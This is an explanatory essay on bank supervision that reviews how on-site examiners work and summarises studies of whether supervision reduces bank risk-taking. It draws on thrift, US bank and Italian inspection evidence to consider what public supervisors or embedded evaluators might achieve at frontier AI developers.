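# Does on-site supervision reduce risk-taking? Evidence from banks and what it implies for frontier AI developers

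## What on-site supervision is and how it could lower risk

In bank supervision, public officials oversee individual banks. They can demand information from a bank and use their own judgement about what it must change. In the United States, three federal agencies do most of this work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and examines national banks, the Federal Reserve oversees the holding companies that own banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and examines many smaller banks. Each of the largest banks has a team of examiners that follows it year-round, and for a long time these teams had desks inside the banks.

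Economists have tried to measure whether this closeness makes banks take less risk. Their results now interest people outside banking because outside evaluators have been working inside Anthropic and OpenAI since October 2026, and several authors want public supervisors there too. Both are frontier AI developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Risk-taking, for a bank or an AI developer, means choices that raise the chance or size of a loss that falls partly on others.

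### Rules and judgement

Regulation sets general rules for all firms of a given type, while supervision deals with one firm at a time. A minimum capital ratio, for example, is a regulation that requires every bank to get at least a certain share of its funding from its owners, who absorb losses first. In the speech *Evolving Bank Supervision*, Hsu (2024), then acting head of the OCC, compared regulation to speed limits and supervision to safe driving.

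The case for having either rests on costs that a bank's owners do not bear. *Bank Supervision* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2020), a review of the economic research, describes the main ones. Deposit insurance shifts part of the loss from a failure onto the insurer. A failing bank that sells assets quickly also drives down their price, which hurts every other bank holding them. Owners and managers who ignore these costs will accept a higher chance of failure than society would choose.

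Daniel Tarullo, a law professor at Harvard, explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) why regulators don't simply write a rule against too much risk. An environmental agency can measure what a plant puts into the air, but nobody can directly measure a bank's chance of failure, so a rule that capped it at 1% would be impossible to enforce. Regulators instead rely on things they can observe, such as capital and liquid assets. These are imperfect measures of risk, so a bank can meet every required ratio while its risk grows. For example, an investor can see from a balance sheet what share of a bank's assets is commercial property loans, but not how carefully the bank made them or what the buildings are worth today.

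Supervisors are meant to fill that gap. Hirtle and Kovner borrow the distinction between hard and soft information from research on lending. Hard information, such as a capital ratio, is easy to verify and quantify. Soft information, such as the quality of a bank's risk management, takes effort to get and judgement to weigh. Off-site supervisors work mainly from the reports banks submit. On-site supervisors gather private information inside the firm by reading loan files and internal memos, questioning staff, and checking single transactions against the bank's own policies.

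On-site supervision depends less on physical presence than its name suggests. Examiners at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who monitored the largest firms spent roughly 90% of their hours on the firms' premises in the decade before 2014, and about 55% in 2014. By then they could access the banks' internal systems remotely, and the New York Fed was moving the teams back to its own offices, partly to keep them independent. Their work still counts as on-site supervision here because they kept their access to private information and their permanent assignment to one firm.

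### A year at a large bank

Those figures come from *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017), which describes step by step how the New York Fed supervised these institutions, using internal data up to 2014. Some names and procedures have changed since, but few public accounts are as detailed, because most supervisory work is confidential.

Each of the largest firms had its own supervisory team, led by a senior officer who dealt with the chief executive and the board. Teams had between eight and 21 members, with an average of twelve, and each worked with about nine specialists in particular risks. With some exceptions, team members had to rotate at least every five years, partly to guard against capture, where supervisors drift towards the outlook of the firm they oversee. The senior officers moved on after an average of 2.3 years.

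There are usually too few examiners to cover everything worth examining, so the cycle begins with a plan. The team identifies the main risks in the bank's business and proposes which ones to look at closely over the coming year. A committee of senior officials from across the Federal Reserve then sets the final priorities, and the bank does not see the plan.

The team then spends much of the year on what supervisors call continuous monitoring. It may request any report or data the bank produces, and it is particularly interested in what managers write for each other and for the board, since this shows what the decision-makers knew. In regular meetings, examiners ask managers how they got comfortable with a decision. They often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem.

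A formal examination goes deeper into one topic. The team sends the bank a letter announcing the examination and listing the information it wants. It sets the questions and procedures in a memo, does the testing, and documents its conclusions for more senior staff to review. It then presents the results to the bank in a "close-out" meeting and follows up with a written report. Hsu, in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), estimated that an examination takes up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks. In 2014, single-firm examinations took only about 25 of the roughly 190 full-time posts that the New York Fed devoted to its largest firms.

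When examiners find a weakness they can issue a supervisory finding, which is a written demand that the firm correct it, short of a formal legal order. Findings are the bottom rungs of a ladder. Eisenbach and colleagues counted what the New York Fed issued to its largest firms, about a dozen of them, between January 2011 and November 2014:

| Action | What it involves | Public? | Number (rounded) |
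|---|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | The firm must fix a weakness within a reasonable time | No | 1,340 |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | The firm must act at once, because the weakness is grave or an earlier criticism had too little effect | No | 160 |
| Memorandum of understanding, or "4(m)" agreement | Covers more serious or multiple weaknesses, often with restrictions while the firm repairs them | No | 20 |
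| Formal action, such as a cease-and-desist order or a fine | Has legal force; a breach can bring further fines, limits on growth or forced sales of assets | Mostly | 20 |

After a finding, the bank typically draws up a repair plan. The team reviews the plan, later checks whether the bank has carried it out, and assesses whether the change will last before closing the finding. This process is slow. The ordinary findings that the New York Fed had closed by November 2014 had taken 1.4 years on average, and the 660 still open had been open for an average of 1.7 years. If a bank takes too long to fix a problem, supervisors can escalate to a formal order, and they can start with one if the problem is serious enough.

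Once a year the team combines its findings into a rating, a step supervisors call the roll-up. The team proposes grades and writes down its reasons, and colleagues challenge them. The senior committee then gives final approval, usually for all the largest firms at the same time so that standards stay consistent.

### The CAMELS rating

Holding companies have a rating system of their own, which the Federal Reserve last replaced in 2018. The rating that runs through most of the research is the one for banks themselves. US supervisors have used it since 1979 and call it CAMELS, after its six components:

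- capital adequacy, or whether the owners' stake is large enough for the risks the bank runs;
- asset quality, or how likely borrowers are to repay;
- management, the examiners' judgement of how well the board and executives govern the bank and control its risks;
- earnings;
- liquidity, or whether the bank can meet withdrawals as they come;
- sensitivity to market risk, such as a rise in interest rates, which supervisors added in 1996.

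Examiners rate each component from 1 (best) to 5 and give the bank a composite rating on the same scale. The composite is a judgement about the whole bank, so a bank with five 2s and a 3 could receive either a 2 or a 3. Under the current text, examiners are to give "special consideration" to management when they set the composite. In May 2026, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the agencies coordinate their standards, proposed deleting that phrase and tying ratings more closely to material financial risks (Federal Register, 2026).

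US agencies are narrowing CAMELS, the rating system that the research on bank ratings concerns. On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC (2026) announced a final revision that keeps the system's basic structure, and it recommended that the agencies adopt it. The OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly, and its examiners will use the old version until the OCC adopts a new one (Newsroom America, *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System*, 2026). The OCC and the FDIC had already told examiners in August to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, 2026).

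Examiners share the grades with the bank's board and senior managers but not with the public. According to Tarullo, a bank with a poor grade still pays higher deposit insurance premiums and must seek approval before changing directors or senior managers. A bank also needs a composite grade of 1 or 2 to share an owner with an investment bank. Supervisors can hold up a merger over doubts about management, and Tarullo suspects that banks are unusually diligent about addressing criticism when they have a merger pending.

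### Detection and deterrence

Supervision might lower risk in two ways, and they leave different traces.

Examiners may detect a risk that the bank has already taken and make the bank address it by writing down bad loans, raising capital or stopping a line of business. This can work even when the bank did not know it was in danger. Alternatively, the bank may avoid a risk because it expects examiners to notice. This kind of deterrence works only on risks that somebody at the bank would knowingly choose, and it produces no findings. A short list of findings may therefore mean either that the bank is behaving well or that the examiners are missing things.

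Supervisors and politicians have disagreed about the main purpose of supervision. The legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown described one such exchange at the event for Brookings' *The History of Bank Supervision in America and the Road Ahead* (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted supervisors to act as cops on the beat, who prevent crime largely by being visible. William Dudley, then president of the New York Fed, replied that they were fire wardens, who in Conti-Brown's telling deal with the fire first and ask afterwards who was smoking.

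A small piece of arithmetic helps to show what deterrence needs. It is an illustration only, with invented numbers. Suppose a firm can take an extra risk that brings it a private gain *g*. Let *p* be the chance that the overseer detects the risk, *q* the chance that the overseer acts on what it finds, and *c* the cost that this action imposes on the firm. A firm that weighs gains against expected costs forgoes the risk when

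*g* < *p* × *q* × *c*.

Suppose *g* = 10, *c* = 30, and moving examiners on site raises *p* from 0.2 to 0.8. If the overseer acts on half of what it finds (*q* = 0.5), the firm's expected cost rises from 3 to 12, which exceeds *g*, so the firm holds back. If the overseer acts on only a tenth of what it finds (*q* = 0.1), the same move raises the expected cost from 0.6 to 2.4, and the firm goes ahead. Even with *p* = 1, the expected cost would then be only 3, so better detection alone could not deter the firm.

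Being on site mainly raises *p*, the chance of catching a particular risk. Examiners who read loan files can see lending standards slip long before the loans go bad and show up in a quarterly report. But a team can be busy without raising *p* much. Hsu worried in his speech that supervisors who fear criticism fall back on checklists that give every item equal weight. A team that works this way can produce many findings and still miss the risk that causes the bank to fail.

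The other two terms, *c* and *q*, depend on supervisors' powers and their willingness to use them, and the history of the OCC shows how a higher *c* can lower *q*. According to Tarullo, for much of its early life the agency could ask a bank to stop an imprudent practice, but it could enforce the request only by closing the bank, and only if the bank had also broken the statute. Closure made *c* extremely high for the bank, but it also cut off credit to the people around it, so the agency often held back and *q* was low. Congress later gave the agencies milder tools, adding cease-and-desist orders and the power to remove bank officials in 1966, and fines in 1978. These hurt a bank far less than closure, and supervisors can use them far more readily.

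Discretion complicates *q* further. Hirtle and Kovner discuss a model by the economists Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend in which supervisors first learn about a bank and then choose a suitable remedy. This flexibility is useful because nobody can write rules in advance for every situation. But once a bank has taken a risk, a supervisor who decides case by case may find that a mild response looks best. A rule that commits the authorities to a harsh response can deter more risk-taking, even if the response turns out harsher than the case deserved.

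The inequality treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but the gain may go to a trader whose bonus is due this year, while the cost falls on shareholders later. It also works badly for a bank that is close to failing, because its owners have little left for a supervisor to take away.

### Why a plain comparison misleads

Comparing the failure rates of closely and lightly supervised banks would give the wrong answer about whether supervision lowers risk, because supervisors choose which banks to supervise closely. In *The Economics of Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2016) studied the working hours of Federal Reserve supervisors and found that supervisors spend more hours on larger, more complex and riskier banks.

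Suppose risky banks would fail 8% of the time if left alone and safe banks 2%. Supervisors concentrate on the risky group and cut its failure rate to 6%. They have prevented a quarter of the failures in that group, but closely supervised banks still fail three times as often as the others, so comparing the two groups is misleading. Following the same banks over time does not remove this selection problem, since *The Economics of Bank Supervision* also documents that supervisors shift their hours in periods of stress, when banks are getting riskier anyway.

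Researchers want a natural experiment, meaning an event that changes supervision for some firms but not for similar ones, for reasons unrelated to their risk. Hirtle and Kovner describe two kinds that economists have used. In one, an agency closes a regional office, leaving nearby banks with supervisors who are farther away. In the other, the authorities move the size threshold that determines how often a bank is examined, so banks of almost the same size have different examination schedules.

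The standard way to analyse such an event is a difference-in-differences comparison, which takes the change over time at the affected banks and subtracts the change over the same period at similar, unaffected banks. For example, suppose the share of bad loans rises from 2.0% to 3.4% at banks whose local supervisory office closed, and from 1.8% to 2.6% at comparable banks elsewhere. The increase is 1.4 percentage points in the first group, but the second group had an increase of 0.8 points without losing its supervisors, perhaps because of a recession. The estimated effect of the closure is therefore the remaining 0.6 points. The two groups need not start at the same level, because the subtraction removes any fixed gap.

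The estimate is valid only if the two groups would have moved in parallel had the office stayed open. Researchers can check whether they did so in the years before the closure, but not whether they would have continued to. If the agency closed the office because the local economy was weakening, the estimate will wrongly attribute the effects of that decline to distance.

Reported bad loans are also an imperfect measure of a bank's condition. Hirtle and Kovner cite work by Berger and Davies, who found that examinations have an auditing effect on the loan values that banks report. Examiners who press a bank to admit its losses can raise its reported bad loans while its real position is improving. When they leave, the reported figure may look better for a while. Studies that use outcomes that are harder to manipulate, such as outright failure, therefore deserve more weight.

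Another limit of these comparisons is that the banks almost always have some supervision both before and after the event, so the estimates measure the effect of changing the amount of supervision rather than introducing it. In an industry that has never had supervisors, the first examiner might have a larger effect than the tenth, or might achieve little until the rest of the supervisory system exists.

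### Supervisors and evaluators

An embedded supervisor is a public official whom an agency stations in one firm, or assigns to it permanently, and whose demands are backed by legal powers. An embedded evaluator works inside an AI developer on behalf of an outside organisation, by agreement and without such powers. Their daily work may look similar, because both read internal documents, question staff and write up their concerns.

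In the inequality, either a supervisor or an evaluator can raise *p* if the access is good enough, but they differ in their effect on *q* and *c*. A supervisor's agency can restrict a bank's growth, fine it or remove its executives. An evaluator who finds a problem has to rely on the developer's own managers to act, or on pressure from customers, the press or a government that hears of it.

Most of what supervisors tell banks is not legally binding, as Tarullo points out, but banks usually comply, knowing that the agency can escalate to stronger measures if they refuse. An evaluator can make the same request of an AI developer, but the developer knows that the evaluator has no stronger measures to use.

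## What happened to bank risk when supervision was cut or increased

Banks may do as supervisors ask because they fear stronger measures, or because they would have been prudent anyway. One way to tell which is to see what they do when the supervisors leave. In September 1983, nearly all the supervisors responsible for savings and loan associations in five US states left at once, for reasons unrelated to the associations' behavior.

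### The move from Little Rock to Dallas

Savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. In 1980 they held about a quarter of the assets of US deposit-taking institutions and roughly half of the country's mortgages. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them, under a board in Washington. The ninth district covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. Its office was in Little Rock, Arkansas, until the board ordered it to move to Dallas.

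Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treat this move as a natural experiment. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, but Arkansas's members of Congress kept it until their influence waned. A government report written before the move found only one main advantage, better transport links. The thrifts themselves did not clearly favour or oppose it.

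The move was hasty and the relocation packages were meagre, so 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned, including its chief. Most of the eleven who went to Dallas were clerical staff or junior assistants. Only two field supervisors remained to cover almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. In the later years of the savings and loan crisis, a supervisor normally handled no more than three thrifts.

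Some oversight continued because the thrift system split the work between two groups. Examiners, who worked for the Washington board, checked a thrift's books against the rules but had no authority to judge what a loan was worth or to ask for corrections. Supervisors, who worked for the regional banks, judged the quality of loans and managers and could press a thrift's directors to change course. The ninth district lost nearly all of its supervisors. It kept most of its examiners, but examinations per thrift fell by 28% in the following year, and many of the remaining examinations were part-day visits instead of the usual several days. The thrifts therefore faced a lower chance of detection and probably a much lower chance that anyone would act on what the examiners found.

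This was especially risky because federal laws of 1980 and 1982 had just given thrifts wider powers to lend on commercial property and to developers, and few of their managers had experience with either. Kandrac and Schlusche measured risk-taking as the share of a thrift's assets held in these loans and in subsidiaries that could do business the thrift itself could not. They compared about 170 federally chartered thrifts in the ninth district with those in the rest of the country. All were subject to the same federal rules, so the comparison separates the effect of supervision from that of regulation.

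At the end of 1982 the risky share averaged 9.8% in the ninth district and 7.3% elsewhere, and the two had been moving in parallel. After the move, it rose by 5.0 percentage points more in the ninth district than elsewhere, or by 3.3 points after adjusting for local economic conditions and differences between thrifts. Those figures are averages up to mid-1985. The gap kept widening and exceeded 7 points by the end of that year. The assets of ninth-district thrifts also grew about 15% to 21% more than those of other thrifts.

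The reported ratio of capital to assets rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points more at ninth-district thrifts than elsewhere. The accounting rules of the time let thrifts count some doubtful items as capital, including goodwill and deferred losses, and the ninth-district thrifts used these more heavily. Without such items, their capital fell by about 1% of assets relative to other thrifts, so an official who looked only at the reported ratio would have wrongly concluded that they were getting safer. The fall was large for an industry whose regulatory net worth had dropped to about 3.5% of assets by the mid-1980s.

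### Whether the examiners' arrival stopped it

At the start of 1986, the chairman of the Washington board borrowed 250 supervisors and examiners from the other eleven districts for a six-week campaign in the ninth. Many thrifts had their first full examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose 76% from the previous year, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice.

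The gap in risky lending then stopped widening. In an earlier version of the study, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) concluded that the additional risk-taking "ceased" after the outside staff arrived. Their quarterly estimates are consistent with this, but they stop in June 1986, about two quarters later. When they extended the sample to later years, the gap became smaller. The price of oil also collapsed in early 1986, which could have ended a property boom in an oil region even without the examiners. The thrifts also still held the loans they had already made. The evidence from the period when supervision returned is therefore weaker than the evidence from when it was cut.

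If the visiting staff did stop the risk-taking, they did it without the soft information that supervisors build up over years with a firm. Kandrac and Schlusche suggest that the staff might have achieved more with it.

### The oil and property cycle

Texas had an energy-driven property boom in the early 1980s, and its thrifts became known as some of the worst offenders in the savings and loan crisis. Thrifts in the region may have taken more risk because of the boom, with the supervisors happening to leave at the same time. Kandrac and Schlusche tested this explanation with several narrower comparisons. The figures below all allow for local conditions and differences between institutions.

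| Comparison | Reason for making it | Extra rise in risky share of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth-district thrifts with all other federal thrifts | Main estimate | 3.3 points |
| Arkansas thrifts with Missouri thrifts | Oil mattered little in either state | 5.0 points |
| Texas thrifts with other ninth-district thrifts | Texas might drive the result | None that is statistically significant |
| Ninth-district thrifts with thrifts in five other oil states | Oil states that kept their supervisors | Close to the main estimate |
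| Ninth-district commercial banks with similar banks elsewhere | Same local economy, different supervisors | None that is statistically significant |

The comparison of Arkansas with Missouri is the most persuasive. Oil made up less than 2% of Arkansas's output on average, yet thrifts there increased risky lending much more than thrifts across the border in Missouri. But the sample is small, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 9 points.

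The last comparison matches each thrift with two commercial banks in the same district that had similar assets, mortgages, deposits and capital. The Federal Home Loan Banks did not supervise these commercial banks, so the move did not change their oversight, and their risky lending did not rise significantly. This is good evidence against a purely regional explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because thrifts had only just gained their wider powers and might have responded to the same boom more strongly than commercial banks.

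Another possibility is that ninth-district thrifts had suffered hidden losses and were gambling to recover. If so, the thrifts with the least capital should have increased their risky lending the most, since they had the least to lose. Kandrac and Schlusche found no such pattern.

These checks make it unlikely that oil explains the rise in risky lending. But only one district lost its supervisors, so if something else happened to thrifts in those five states in late 1983, the estimate would include its effect too. The estimates are also probably less precise than they look, because the margins of error allow for correlation between thrifts in the same county, but the supervisors left every county in the district at once.

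### Failures and what they cost

Some risky lending pays off, so extra risk isn't necessarily harmful. To estimate the harm, Kandrac and Schlusche first measured how strongly each kind of risk predicted failure among thrifts outside the ninth district between 1983 and 1990. They then applied those relationships to the extra risk that ninth-district thrifts had taken. By this calculation, the loss of supervision raised the chance of failure by 5 percentage points, compared with a failure rate of 26% elsewhere. That amounts to about 24 additional failures, at a cost to the deposit insurance fund of $5.4 billion. The number of additional failures is a projection, and Kandrac and Schlusche describe their method as naive.

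Thrifts that failed in the ninth district cost the insurance fund 30 to 48 percentage points more, as a share of their assets, than failed thrifts elsewhere. Delay in closing them seems to be one reason. The odds that a failed thrift had already been below the minimum capital requirement a year before it failed were roughly three times as high in the ninth district as elsewhere. An insolvent thrift that stays open can keep making bad loans, and the insurer pays for them later.

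The oil objection is stronger here because this comparison covers failures up to 1990 and has no baseline from before the move, so it can't subtract differences that already existed. A regional property slump would also have made failed property lenders costlier to close. Failed commercial banks in the same district were not especially expensive to close, which counts against a regional explanation, although they may have held different loans.

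*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy and play an important part in making troubled banks recognise losses and in closing those banks. So some of the harm from losing supervisors may come from banks that they could not have saved but would have closed sooner.

### More hours at the largest banks in a district

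The Little Rock episode was an extreme cut in supervision. A more common policy question is whether it helps to give more attention to banks that already have supervisors. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) used an accident of geography to answer it.

The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies through twelve regional Reserve Banks. Their districts have kept the same boundaries for about a century, while banks have grown unevenly across them. At the end of 2014, a company with $19 billion in assets was the second largest in the Minneapolis district, while the sixth to tenth largest in the New York district averaged $291 billion. If each Reserve Bank focuses most on the largest firms in its district, two similar companies will get different amounts of attention depending on where they are headquartered.

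Confidential records of supervisors' working hours from 2006 to 2014 show that top banks received more than twice the hours expected from their size, complexity, performance and ratings. Hirtle and her co-authors defined a top bank as one of the five largest in its district, or one close in size to the fifth.

The study then matched each top bank with two banks from other districts that were similar in size, complexity, local market share and type of business, but were not at the top in their own districts. It compared their results from 1991 to 2014. The share of troubled loans was 0.48 percentage points lower at the top banks, or about a quarter less. Their profits were also steadier, with a standard deviation 60% as large as that of the matched banks.

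The top banks had similar average profits to the matched banks and did not grow significantly more slowly. They set aside about as much for loan losses despite having fewer bad loans, which suggests that they were more cautious.

Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20% more supervisory hours would reduce the volatility of a bank's profits by 9% to 10%. A bank would need additional capital worth roughly 1.5% to 2% of its assets to get equally far from default without the extra hours. They caution that this does not mean a regulator could simply swap capital for hours.

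Most of the difference in bad loans appears in downturns, when losses rise less at the top banks. This holds for home loans, commercial property loans and business loans, but not for consumer loans. The difference in the volatility of profits also grows in downturns, but not by a statistically significant amount. If closer supervision helps mainly in bad years, a few calm years after a cut in supervision, such as the narrower examinations that US agencies adopted in 2026, are weak evidence that the cut was safe.

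It is less clear what the extra hours do. Top banks did not receive more supervisory findings than the matched banks, and they were no more likely to have a chief risk officer or a risk committee. The extra scrutiny could deter banks from taking risks that would lead to findings. Examiners could also persuade managers informally, or top banks could differ in some way unrelated to supervision.

The last possibility is the main weakness of the study. Banks aren't randomly assigned to be large in their district, and a leading regional bank might have more loyal customers or better managers than a similar bank in a crowded financial centre. With controls for conditions in each district and quarter, top banks still had steadier profits and share prices, but the difference in the overall share of bad loans was no longer statistically significant. The steadier share prices are useful evidence because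 a bank can't adjust them through its accounts. Banks that entered or left the top group provide little evidence, since 96% of top banks stay in the group from one quarter to the next.

### More frequent examinations at small banks

A size limit in US law gives a cleaner comparison. Since the early 1990s, examiners have had to visit most banks at least every 12 months, but a small bank in good condition can qualify for a visit every 18 months. The size limit for well-rated banks was $250 million in assets from 1997, and a 2006 law raised it to $500 million.

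Rezende and Wu compared banks on either side of the limit in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2013), using data on more than 7,500 banks from 1994 to 2012. They kept only banks that met every other condition for the longer interval. A bank just above the limit should resemble one just below it in most ways except its examination schedule, and in practice its examinations were about 98 days closer together. The limit also moved from $250 million to $500 million in assets. Anything else that affects banks at $250 million should still affect them after the move, so Rezende and Wu can subtract that effect.

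They estimated the effect of shortening the gap between examinations by 100 days:

| Outcome in the following year | Typical level | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Loans in trouble, as a share of all loans | About 1% | Down 0.64 points |
| Loans written off, as a share of all loans | About 0.4% | Down 0.09 points |
| Return on shareholders' equity | About 12% | Up 1.68 points |

A simple comparison of banks with longer and shorter gaps between examinations found almost no relationship between examinations and bad loans, which is expected when supervisors choose to visit risky banks more often.

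The fall in write-offs helps to rule out the possibility that frequent examinations reduced the stock of bad loans simply by making banks write them off sooner, because write-offs should then have risen at first. The effects on bad loans and write-offs were still present three years after the change in frequency, but the effect on profits had gone.

The size of the main effect is hard to believe, because it implies that moving an examination forward by about three months removes more than half of a typical bank's bad loans. The estimate is smaller, 0.42 points, among national banks, which have only one supervising agency. In a 2014 presentation of the study, Rezende and Wu reported 0.73 points for banks within $50 million of a limit. The direction of the effect is consistent across samples, but its exact size is less certain.

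In *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"*, Emmons (2012), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, argued that Rezende and Wu's title was too broad because they studied small community banks and offered no general evidence about large US banks or other countries. Rezende and Wu accept much of this in their conclusion, writing that their results may apply less to banks far from the size limits. Their sample also leaves out badly rated banks, where supervisors may have the most to correct.

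Sun (2014), in a discussion of the paper, pointed out that the rise in profits is puzzling. If examinations lower a bank's risk and raise its returns, the bank was previously missing a chance to reduce risk without giving up profit. A bank that deliberately takes risks for profit should earn less when examiners stop it. One explanation is that examiners find problems the managers had missed. Another is that some risks benefit a manager or a loan officer but not the owners, in which case supervisors help the owners as well as the public. Hirtle and colleagues favour something like the second explanation for their own results, though neither study tests it directly.

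Earlier cross-country research had suggested the opposite. Rezende and Wu quote the economist Ross Levine, who concluded in 2005 that in most countries stronger official powers over banks hurt bank development and led to more corruption in lending. Those studies mostly measured supervisors' legal powers rather than how often they visited banks, so both results can be true. But the cross-country findings suggest that the US estimates depend on institutions that some countries lack.

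### What a model predicts if hours fall

Natural experiments show what happened to particular banks. To predict the effect of a system-wide cut in supervision, economists also need to know how supervisors would spread their remaining hours. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) model this in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, the later version of their paper *The Economics of Bank Supervision*, using the hours that Federal Reserve staff spent on about 770 bank holding companies between 1998 and 2014.

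In the model, each district has a fixed number of hours and divides them among its banks to keep the chance of trouble low, giving some banks more weight than others. A bank's chance of distress in the following year is

Φ(*r* − *γ* × *s*), where *s* = log *H* − *α* × log *A*.

Here *r* is the bank's own riskiness, *H* is the hours supervisors spend on it, and *A* is its assets. The function Φ converts the result into a probability. *γ* measures how well supervision works, and *α* measures how quickly the hours needed grow with the bank's size. The estimated *α* is about 0.6, so a bank that is 10% larger needs only about 6% more hours for the same effect.

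Estimating *γ* requires differences in supervisory hours that do not come from a bank's own risk. The paper uses three: a bank gets fewer hours when other banks in its district need more, it gets extra hours when it is among the largest in its district, and some smaller banks are examined only every second year. All three give broadly similar estimates.

The main measure is severe stress, which means that a bank fails or receives one of the two worst ratings. An average bank has a 5.3% chance of this in a given year, and doubling the hours supervisors spend on it would lower that chance by about 2.3 percentage points. The benefit is close to zero for banks with the best rating and about 8 points for banks with poor ratings. Supervision mainly prevents very bad results and has little effect on average ones.

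The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of a cut. Halving a bank's hours lowers log *H* by as much as doubling them raises it. If supervisors halved the hours at every bank, the average chance of severe stress would rise by roughly two to three percentage points, from 5.3% to about 8%. They could limit the increase by taking more of the hours from safe banks.

The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by about half after the financial crisis, but too slowly to keep up with the number of banks in trouble. Using the model, Eisenbach and his co-authors estimate that if the Fed had already had its 2014 staffing in 2007, bank distress would have been about 10% lower during the crisis and its immediate aftermath.

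After 2008, supervisors shifted their attention to the largest banks, and the share of staff devoted to smaller banks fell by roughly half, which was close to a cut in their supervision. According to the model, risk fell at large banks but rose by more at small ones, so the average bank became riskier. The shift may still have been worthwhile because the failure of a large bank does more damage to everyone else, though the model does not determine how much more.

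These predictions become less reliable the further they move from the hours that banks actually received. For example, the estimated effect of doubling hours is to reduce the chance of outright failure by about 1 percentage point, but that chance averages only 0.5% and can't fall below zero. The estimate therefore describes the effect of small changes better than that of a doubling.

Almost all of the economists who produced these estimates worked for the Federal Reserve, which is itself a bank supervisor. All the studies except the Little Rock one also depend on the Fed's confidential data, so outsiders can't easily check their results. The Little Rock study is easier to check because it uses the thrifts' own financial reports, and it concerns an agency other than the Fed.

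### The first hour and the additional hour

We can't combine these results into a single curve that shows how risk falls as supervision rises, with the Little Rock move showing the effect of the first hours and the other studies showing the effect of additional ones. One reason is that the studies measure different outcomes in different periods.

Losing supervisors was also likely to do unusual harm in the ninth district in 1983, because thrifts had thin capital, insured deposits and new powers that their managers barely understood. A cut of the same size at well-capitalised banks in a familiar business might have done much less harm. The thrifts also kept some oversight, since examiners still visited and the federal rules still applied.

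In the model by Eisenbach and colleagues, the shape of the curve relating supervision hours to bank risk is an assumption. The formula uses the logarithm of hours, so each additional hour reduces risk less than the one before, and a bank that received no hours would be certain to fail. This is a reasonable approximation for banks that already receive a normal amount of supervision, but it can't show how much the first hour reduces risk.

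Removing supervisors is also different from introducing them. The thrifts had been under federal supervision for about fifty years before 1983, so they already had records and reporting habits that outside staff could use when they arrived in 1986. AI developers have never had supervisors, so the first ones would have to create those records and habits.

The studies provide little evidence about the effect of adding staff to a large permanent team. The average bank holding company in the sample of Eisenbach and colleagues received about 1,500 hours of supervision a year, less than one full-time supervisor would provide, so doubling it would add less than one person. The largest New York firms had teams of about twelve people in 2014, plus specialists. Rezende and Wu's results come from small banks, and Hirtle and colleagues had to leave out the largest firms because no other district had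 a comparable bank with less supervision.

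## What single inspections and stricter examiners changed at banks

Studies of staffing show how risk changes when banks get more or less supervision, but they rarely show what the supervisors did to change it. A single inspection is easier to study because a team arrives at the bank on a recorded date, reads its loan files for some weeks and leaves. Economists in Italy and Portugal have matched the dates of inspections to national registers of bank loans to see how each bank treated its borrowers before and after. In the United States, others have compared the same bank under lenient and strict examiners.

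### Why banks keep lending to firms that cannot repay

Both European studies concern a practice called evergreening. Suppose a bank has lent €10 million to a builder who can no longer repay, and the bank could recover only €6 million. If it admits this, it records a loss of €4 million and its capital falls by that amount. If it instead lends the builder another €500,000 to cover the interest, the old loan still counts as good and the bank's reported capital does not fall. Economists call a borrower that survives this way a zombie firm.

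Banks with little capital to spare are the most tempted to hide losses, and a stricter capital rule can increase that temptation. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, by Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, cites work by Blattner, Farinha and Rebelo, who found that higher capital requirements in Portugal gave banks more reason to hide losses and so did not curb zombie lending.

Once an inspector makes the bank record the €4 million loss, the bank no longer has a reason to make the new loan, because the loan can't hide the loss and would only put another €500,000 at risk. This lowers *g*, the bank's private gain from the risk, in the inequality from the first section. It works even if the bank does not fear another visit.

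### How the banks came to be inspected

The Bank of Italy inspects the country's small cooperative lenders, known as mutual banks, without warning. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2019) studied these inspections from 2010 to 2017. A typical team had five people, three from Rome and two from the local office, and took 66 days. The inspectors could read credit applications, documents on collateral and the bank's emails with its borrowers, none of which a bank includes in its regular reports.

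Each year the Bank of Italy excludes the mutual banks that pass a set of standard tests. That leaves about 143, which on average have more bad loans and less capital than the rest. A computer program ranks them using data on their condition, their organisation, their region and the time since their last inspection. The central bank then inspects as many as its staff in each region can manage, about 77 in an average year. The other 66 or so serve as the comparison group.

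Passalacqua and colleagues argue that, among the eligible banks, the choice of which to inspect is as good as random. Inspected and uninspected banks looked alike beforehand on everything the researchers checked except profitability, and a bank's place in the ranking did not predict its condition. But the formula is secret, and the researchers could see ranks only for the banks that inspectors reached. Supervisors also add about seven banks a year by hand, for example after a whistleblower's tip. A second comparison, between banks inspected early in a year and banks inspected later in the same year, avoids much of this problem and gives similar results.

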